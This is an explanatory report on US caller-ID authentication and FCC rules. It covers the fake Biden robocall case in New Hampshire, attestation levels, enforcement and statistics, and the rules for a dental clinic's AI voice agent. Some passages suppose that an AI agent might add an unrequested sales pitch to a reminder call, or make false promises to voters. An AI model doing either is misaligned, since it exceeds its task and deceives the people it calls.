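| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | The clinic's AI agent calls through an internet phone service and displays the office number, which the service hasn't checked |
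| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller | A US company passes on a call from abroad |

A company may also use C if it can't meet the conditions for A or B.

The internet phone service in the second example can raise the agent's calls to level A if it obtains evidence that the clinic is allowed to use the office number. The standard accepts a business agreement as evidence, for example, even if another phone company assigned the number. This exception lets businesses display one number while using several phone companies, and Lingo relied on it in New Hampshire.

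### A valid signature on a false number

Lingo first told the FCC that its equipment had given Life's calls level A "inadvertently". A month later it said instead that it allowed customers to display other phone companies' numbers at level A if they certified that they had checked their own clients' numbers. Life had certified this on a one-page checkbox form dated July 2, 2021, more than two years before Kramer chose Sullivan's number.

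The FCC's settlement *Order* (2024) records two further reasons: Lingo had researched Life in the past and had 16 years of experience with Life's calls. These are fair reasons to believe that Lingo knew its customer, which is the second condition for level A. But they don't show that Life's client had the right to use Sullivan's number, and Lingo did nothing more to check.

The voter's phone company relied on Lingo, Lingo relied on Life, and Life's sister company had accepted the number from Kramer. Any of these companies could have discovered the problem by calling Sullivan's number and asking whoever answered to confirm a code. The signature was valid because Lingo had signed the token and nobody had changed it since, so checking the signature could detect a forged token but not a signer's mistake about its customer.

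Lingo maintained that it had followed all the rules, and it had some basis for this, since a business agreement can count as evidence under the standard. The FCC replied that a general form couldn't link Life to a number that wasn't on it, and that Lingo had no practice of checking whether such forms were reliable. One commissioner supported the notice in a separate statement but cautioned against "rulemaking through enforcement", or punishing a company under standards stricter than the agency's written rules (FCC, 2024). The caution was reasonable, but Lingo would have had trouble defending this form under any reading of the standard that requires a "verified association" with the number.

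Level B would have been accurate, because Lingo knew Life. It probably wouldn't have stopped the calls, since many legitimate calls have level B too. The FCC argues that level A made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. It also believes Lingo would probably have discovered the hoax by checking its customer properly.

Kramer could also have obtained level A honestly by renting a New Hampshire number from Lingo. Recipients would then have seen an unfamiliar local number instead of Sullivan's, but heard the same voice. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't check what the caller says or whether a machine is speaking.

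### How the signature helps to trace a call

Even on these calls, the signature correctly identified Lingo, which matters for traceback, the process of finding out where an illegal call came from. Without a signature, an investigator asks the voter's phone company which company delivered the call to it, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the start. If three other companies carried the call between Lingo and the voter's company, the investigator learns Lingo's name only after four inquiries. With a signature, the voter's company can read Lingo's name from the certificate.

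A signature doesn't show who Lingo's customer was working for, so investigators had to trace the rest of the chain through the companies' records. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, identified Lingo as the company that had put the calls on the network. Lingo then named Life, Life named Voice Broadcasting, and investigators traced the calls to Kramer, who admitted responsibility.

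The traceback group gave the FCC its findings by January 31, ten days after the calls. On February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and announced that other phone companies could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if the company didn't act within 48 hours. That threat is probably worse for a phone company than a fine, because its honest customers would lose service too. Lingo replied the next day.

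State attorneys general also used signatures as evidence in a later letter to Lingo. The State AG Task Force (2025) complained in April 2025 that suspicious calls were still coming through Lingo despite repeated traceback notices. It cited 120 calls that the company ZipDX had identified over six months, all of which Lingo had signed at level C. That level was correct if Lingo didn't know the callers, but using it doesn't excuse a company from acting when it learns that the calls are illegal.

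Tracing has shown that much of the problem comes from a few companies. The FCC cites a ZipDX analysis in which 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls examined. The FCC's database lists more than 10,800 voice providers, so those 45 would be about 0.4% of them. Yet the Governance Authority told the FCC that the only companies whose right to sign calls it had permanently withdrawn on its own initiative were those that didn't pay their fees or report their revenue. It has also acted after FCC enforcement cases, and it says some companies corrected their mistakes after complaints.

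### Fines, an acquittal and an unpaid judgment

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | $1 million settlement in August 2024, half of the proposed fine |
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million fine in September 2024 |
| New Hampshire's criminal case against Kramer | Acquittal on all charges in June 2025 |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Settlements with the three companies, and a judgment of $22,500 against Kramer in November 2025 |

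The FCC had proposed fining Lingo $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that it had verified. Under the settlement, Lingo must confirm its customers' identities with independent records. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reports that Lingo may give level A only to calls that display a number it supplied. That rule would have prevented the false signatures in New Hampshire. But a clinic that calls through Lingo and displays an office number from another company can't get level A, even if it can prove the number is its own.

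The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. He never responded substantively to the agency's charges. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he told the criminal court he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply, because the national party had not approved the primary's date and the vote was therefore only a straw poll. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that the jury cleared him of every charge. Because he was charged only with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, the verdict didn't settle whether he had unlawfully displayed Sullivan's number.

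The civil case required less proof, and Kramer lost it by not appearing. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculated $2,500 for each of the three voters ($500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law), then tripled that amount because he acted knowingly. The final order also banned him from doing the same again nationwide. All three voters had recognized the call as fake and voted anyway.

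Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. The FCC can't sue to collect its fines, so it has to refer them to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) found that the department had actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. The company that signed the calls has therefore been easier to hold accountable than the man who ordered them. Future callers may conclude that they risk little as long as some phone company will carry their calls.

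### How many calls arrive with a signature

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). This was the highest share since TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, began publishing the figures in 2021. The data come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products, so they may not represent the whole country.

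TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest phone companies was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller companies. The largest companies' share had barely changed from 86% in 2024 (TNS, 2025).

The main reason for the gap is old equipment. An internet-based call begins with a text-based message between computers, which has room for the token in a header. Older switched networks set up calls with a different signaling system, which has no place for it. If Lingo signs a call and passes it to a company that still uses an old switch, the call goes through but the token is lost. Because one old section anywhere along the route is enough to lose the token, the voter's phone company can receive an unsigned call even if its own network is fully modern. Phone companies can send the token separately over the internet, but this works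 only if the companies at both ends take part.

Robocallers and the companies that serve them can exploit this. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some companies sign calls as required and then deliberately route them through an old section to hide who signed them. The evidence is indirect, because a token lost on purpose looks the same as one lost by accident. Investigators can still trace such calls, but only by asking one company after another.

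Because 45% of calls arrive unsigned, a phone company can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud. If it blocked all unsigned calls, it would cut off many legitimate callers just because their calls pass through an old switch.

### How many robocalls have level A

TransNexus also reports what share of calls at each level are robocalls. The next table applies its August 2026 percentages to 10,000 arriving calls.

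| Level | Calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 |
| B | 570 | 22 |
| C | 800 | 62 |

By this calculation, 54 of 138 signed robocalls, or 39%, had level A. The result is approximate because the three levels add up to only 4,750 calls, although 5,480 arrived with a signature. TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

The FCC cites a higher figure from Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities. Numeracle told the agency in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had level A. The lower figure covers robocalls, many of which are legal, such as school closure notices. Both figures show that level A is common on the calls that STIR/SHAKEN was supposed to expose.

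In the TransNexus data, a call with level C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with level A. But a phone company that blocked every level C call would stop 62 robocalls and 738 other calls. Phone companies therefore combine the level with other evidence, such as how many calls a number makes and how quickly people hang up.

A robocaller can rent a number and use it openly, so a robocall with level A isn't proof that the signer made a mistake. Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence of mistakes, since no caller can have a right to a number that isn't in service. TNS reported to the FCC that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers had given level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57% for the other carriers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers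 and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. Lingo's mistake was thus common, and in May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each level.

The companies that sign the highest proportions of robocalls give level A especially often. In August 2026 the ten worst in the TransNexus data gave it to 71% of the calls they signed. They have a financial reason to give a high level, because they earn money from calls that get through and other companies are less likely to block calls with a high level.

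### Other countries

Canada has required phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based calls since November 2021. France has required them to authenticate callers' numbers and cut off calls that fail authentication since October 2024.

The United Kingdom's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce caller authentication for now, partly because of its cost and uncertain benefits. It has concentrated instead on having phone companies block calls from abroad that falsely display British numbers. This requires no certificates or signatures, but it wouldn't have stopped a campaign like Kramer's, in which a domestic phone company put the calls on the network.

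## Rules for AI voice agents that place calls: the FCC from 2024 to 2026

The signature on a phone call concerns the number the call displays, but US rules also cover the voice and some of what it says. Suppose a dental clinic uses an AI agent to phone patients the day before their appointments. A separate company operates the agent, sells this service to many clinics, and buys phone lines from a phone company.

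### A reminder call under the rules in force

The clinic can display its main number when the agent calls from a different line. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) gives this as an example of lawful spoofing. Displaying the main number also helps patients, who reach the reception desk if they call back.

A phone company may hire another firm to run the software that signs its calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate. The voice agent's operator doesn't sign calls unless it counts as a phone company.

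An operator may count as a voice service provider without realizing it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC interprets "voice service" broadly enough to include companies that resell phone service without owning a network, whatever they call their product. The FCC worries that some of these companies don't think the rules apply to them. An operator that sells clinics an agent and phone service in one package could well be one of these companies. If so, it would have to file a plan against illegal robocalls in the FCC's database, and other phone companies could accept its calls only while it was listed there.

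The clinic needs a patient's consent before the agent calls her cell phone. When someone knowingly gives a business their number, the FCC has long treated that as permission for ordinary calls, so a patient who left her number when booking has normally consented to a reminder. The FCC also exempts some healthcare calls from this requirement, including appointment reminders, if they cost the patient nothing and meet several other conditions.

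Telemarketing requires written consent (Squire Patton Boggs, *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA*, 2024). If the agent confirms an appointment and then offers a discount on teeth whitening, the reminder becomes a sales call. A recording includes such an offer only if somebody records it, but an agent that composes its own sentences might add one, so the operator has to keep it from selling. In the New Hampshire case, the court started from $500 a call under federal law. At that rate, 300 unlawful calls would cost the clinic $150,000, or $450,000 if a court tripled the damages.

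At the start of the call, the agent must identify the business responsible. "Hello, this is Hillside Dental" is enough. The agent must also give a phone number for the clinic, although Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that the FCC is considering changes to this rule. The FCC doesn't require the agent to say that it is an AI. An agent that introduces itself as Emma breaks none of these rules, but state laws may be stricter.

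A clinic has to stop calling a patient who asks it to. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers*, prerecorded calls to cell phones must also include a simple, automated way to opt out. In 2025 the FCC planned to repeal these requirements but dropped the plan after consumer groups objected. Patients usually opt out of recorded calls by pressing a key, but a patient talking to an agent may say "I'd rather you didn't ring me at work" in the middle of a conversation about parking. The agent has to recognize whether that is a request to stop, and if it is, the clinic has to record it before the next round of calls.

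### The ruling of February 2024

The consent requirement comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law that restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the law applies to conversational agents, which an operator might have disputed because these agents don't play recordings. The FCC released the ruling on February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the imitation of President Biden's voice.

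The FCC considers AI-generated voices artificial "because a person is not speaking them" (JD Supra, *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*). It also refused to exempt technology that claims to provide "the equivalent of a live agent" (Texas Bankers Association, *FCC rules consent required for AI use*, 2024). An agent that talks as well as a person therefore needs the same consent as a recording. According to Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024), the ruling took effect immediately because it only clarified existing rules, and the law's many exemptions still apply.

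Squire Patton Boggs corrects some news reports that described the ruling as a ban on AI in phone calls. The next table applies the FCC's reasoning to four things the clinic might do.

| What the clinic does | Does the ruling require consent? |
|---|---|
| Its agent phones a patient | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Its receptionist phones and reads a script written by AI | No, because a person is speaking |
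| Its agent answers when a patient phones the clinic | No, because the patient placed the call |
| It texts a reminder written by AI | No, though other rules cover text messages |

Calls are harder to classify when a person chooses the words but an AI produces the sound. Call centers can use software that changes a worker's accent as she speaks. Someone who can't speak might type her words and have an AI voice read them aloud. If the law treats that voice as artificial, she needs a friend's consent before calling their cell phone, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

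The ruling is also only the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretations of this law. A court could therefore decide that a conversational agent's voice isn't "artificial", although that would depart from the word's ordinary meaning.

### A petition to exempt political calls

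On August 31, 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to allow noncommercial political calls to cell phones with prerecorded or artificial voices, including AI voices, without the recipient's consent (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days.

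Club for Growth argues that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also argues that the current rules restrict free speech, and points out that political groups can already make unsolicited automated calls to landlines. That is inconsistent, but the FCC could also fix it by restricting landline calls. People carry their cell phones with them, so unwanted calls to cell phones interrupt them more.

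If the three-call limit applies to each caller separately, as it presumably would, 20 groups active in a close race could call the same voter 60 times in a month, an average of twice a day. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

The exemption would cover conversational AI agents as well as recordings. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an agent could make false promises about a candidate or give voters incomplete information. Such calls would also be harder to investigate than the New Hampshire calls, because an agent can say something different each time. In New Hampshire, every voter heard the same recording, so one saved copy showed what the campaign had told thousands of people. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that voters might not know what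 the agent does with their answers.

Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. But a campaign that calls without consent now breaks the law whatever its message, and that violation is much easier to prove than deception.

The FCC accepted replies to the public's comments until October 19. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still described the petition as pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections. The FCC doesn't appear to have ruled on it since.

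### The 2024 proposal to announce AI calls

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated. The official summary of the proposal (2024) also mentions removing obstacles to helpful uses of AI, such as improving phone access for people with disabilities.

The FCC chose a very broad definition of an AI-generated call. According to an objection by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024), it covers any call whose voice or text comes from a tool that relies on machine learning or just on "computational technology", and it counts recorded voices as well as artificial ones. The clinic's old reminder system, which inserted a name and a time into a recorded sentence, arguably fits that definition too. If callers had to announce all such calls as AI, patients would learn little from the announcement about whether they could have a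 conversation with the voice.

The consultants had a weaker argument against the announcement itself. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports their complaint that a voter "may have already hung up" while the caller reads the disclosure. But a sentence like "I'm an AI assistant" takes about two seconds to say. A voter who hangs up at that point probably does so because she doesn't want to talk to an AI, and the announcement is meant to give her that choice.

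The FCC also wanted callers to mention AI when they asked for consent. The clinic's patients would have had to agree to AI calls specifically, even if they had already agreed to automated reminders. The privacy group EPIC and other consumer advocates replied that many calls that use generative AI don't need this additional consent.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become a rule, and the FCC doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it.

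### No label for AI in a signed call

The patient hears a spoken announcement only after she answers. If the signed data identified the caller as an AI, her phone could display this while ringing or send the call to voicemail. But none of the token's five entries describes the voice, and the certificate identifies only the phone company. Calls from the clinic's agent and its receptionist can have tokens that differ only in the time and the tracing code.

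Branded calling adds information that people can read. The phone displays a verified business name, and it may also show a logo and the reason for the call. An IETF standard called Rich Call Data lets the signing company include these details in the token. For the clinic, it would add two entries like these:

```
"crn":"Appointment tomorrow",
"rcd":{"nam":"Hillside Dental"}
```

The entry "crn" contains the reason for the call, and "nam" contains the caller's name. The standard has no separate entry for AI, but the reason is free text, so the clinic could write "AI assistant, appointment tomorrow". A phone could display that but couldn't reliably filter calls by it, because businesses would word it differently.

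Even a standard label would depend on the caller's honesty. The phone company signs the token before anyone speaks, so it can confirm who made the declaration but not whether the voice will be a person's or an AI's. The receptionist may also take over from the agent after a minute, or the agent from the receptionist. As with email, a missing label wouldn't show that a person was calling.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed a rule on verified caller names in its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025). Some phones display an indicator, such as a check mark, when a call has level A. Under the proposal, a phone company that sends this indicator to a phone would also have to send the caller's verified identity. This would fix a weakness, since a check mark beside an unfamiliar number does not identify the caller. The FCC's later summary of the proposal mentions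 names but no label for AI.

The displayed name helps the clinic only if it is the clinic's own, because the phone company's direct customer is the operator, which patients have never heard of. Someone has to confirm that Hillside Dental exists, that it hired the operator and that the displayed number belongs to it. A name verified by the signing company should be more reliable than one looked up from the displayed number, as in New Hampshire, provided the company checks more than a form.

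In 2024 the FCC also asked about technology that could alert people to AI-generated calls. Such a tool wouldn't need the caller's cooperation, but it would presumably have to analyze the voice during the call. It could mistakenly flag a person whose voice sounds synthetic over a poor connection, and some people won't want software to monitor their conversations.

### Proposals for phone companies and their customers

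Most of the FCC's proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply to phone companies, not to the people or agents that place calls. None of the proposals appears to have become a rule by early December 2026. This table separates them from the rules already in force.

| Subject | Rule in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's name | No general duty to send a verified name | Send one with any level A indicator (October 2025) |
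| Customers | Know them, and take effective measures against illegal calls | Set requirements for identifying them, with checks, records and repeat checks (April 2026) |
| Attestation levels | Follow the industry's technical standard | Define the levels, and what each requires, in FCC rules (May 2026) |
| Companies that hand over calls | Take reasonable steps against high volumes of illegal traffic | Verify their details, monitor their calls and refuse likely sources (May 2026) |
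| Robocall database | File, and accept calls directly only from listed companies | Stricter filing, and more ways to keep bad companies out (July 2026) |

The May proposal on attestation levels addresses the kind of argument Lingo made in the New Hampshire case, where it cited the industry standard to defend its checkbox form. If the FCC's rules listed acceptable and unacceptable evidence, phone companies would find such a form harder to defend, and honest companies would know in advance what the agency expects.

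The FCC also wants the company that serves the caller directly to choose the level. In the clinic's case, that might be the operator, if it resells phone service. This makes sense because the operator has a contract with the clinic and can check its number, while the phone company further along knows only the operator. But an operator that signs up clinics through a web page in five minutes may also know little about them, and it has the same financial reason as other phone companies to choose a high level.

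The same proposal would require phone companies to vet the companies that hand calls to them. TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026), where "adopted" refers to the vote to propose the rules, explains that a phone company would have to collect business information directly from each one, verify it, keep the records for four years and continuously analyze that company's calls. The continuous analysis is more useful than the records, because a company can have perfect paperwork and still carry illegal calls.

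### Identity checks on customers

On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed stricter identity checks. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) gives the reason: "some originating providers are not doing enough to vet their customers". The existing rule requires phone companies to know their customers but lets them decide how, so a company that earns money from every call may decide that a name and a credit card are enough.

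These checks would be a small nuisance for the clinic, since its name, address and license are probably public anyway. They could do more harm to private customers, especially if phone companies ask for government identification. Someone hiding from a violent partner may need a phone that nobody can connect to her, and some people have no valid identification. The records would also attract thieves. US officials said in late 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into US phone companies and stolen customers' call records, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). Any passport copies stored in the same systems could have been stolen too.

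The FCC could avoid much of this harm by requiring document checks only for customers who place calls in bulk, since a person with one prepaid phone can't run a sizable robocall campaign. It is reasonable to expect a company that wants to make 10,000 calls an evening to prove who it is.

Checking a direct customer also does not identify the customer's own clients. In the New Hampshire case, Lingo would not have learned about Steve Kramer from a copy of Life Corporation's registration papers. Operators of AI agents are in the same position as Life, between the phone company and the business that wants the calls. If the phone company that signs the calls checks only the operator, a fraudster can hire the operator and remain unknown to the phone company.

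### Excluding phone companies from the network

The FCC can already bar phone companies that break its rules from US networks. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that the agency barred eight in November 2026 for repeatedly failing to answer robocall traceback requests, which are due within 24 hours. Other phone companies had two days from November 13 to stop accepting their calls.

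Eight companies are less than 0.1% of those in the robocall database. A bigger problem is that the owners of a banned company can register a new one and file again. The July proposal therefore includes measures to keep such companies from returning, tools for removing companies, and possible audits. This matters to honest operators too, because if their phone company is removed from the database, the clinic's reminders stop along with the illegal calls.

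On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers, as Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. This was an order, not another proposal. An internet phone company with direct access gets numbers from the national numbering system instead of through another phone company. AsiaOne says this is much cheaper and makes advanced features easier to offer.

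Robocallers want phone numbers because calls from a rented number can get level A attestation without spoofing. In December 2025 the FCC put all internet phone companies with direct access to phone numbers under the same rules, and asked how to restrict access for companies it considers security risks.

The FCC said the November order was meant to keep numbers from "bad actors" behind illegal robocalls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the agency had acted "without any factual basis" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access* (2026). The order may reduce robocalls only modestly, because it concerns direct access and the three firms could presumably still get numbers through another phone company, which would then be responsible for the calls. The security argument is easier to follow, since the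 FCC had already barred the three from providing international phone service to the United States.

Before the vote, the FCC also planned to bar internet phone companies that use equipment from Huawei, ZTE and others on its list of security risks. A clinic probably doesn't know whose equipment carries its reminders, so the operator of its agent would have to ask the phone company.
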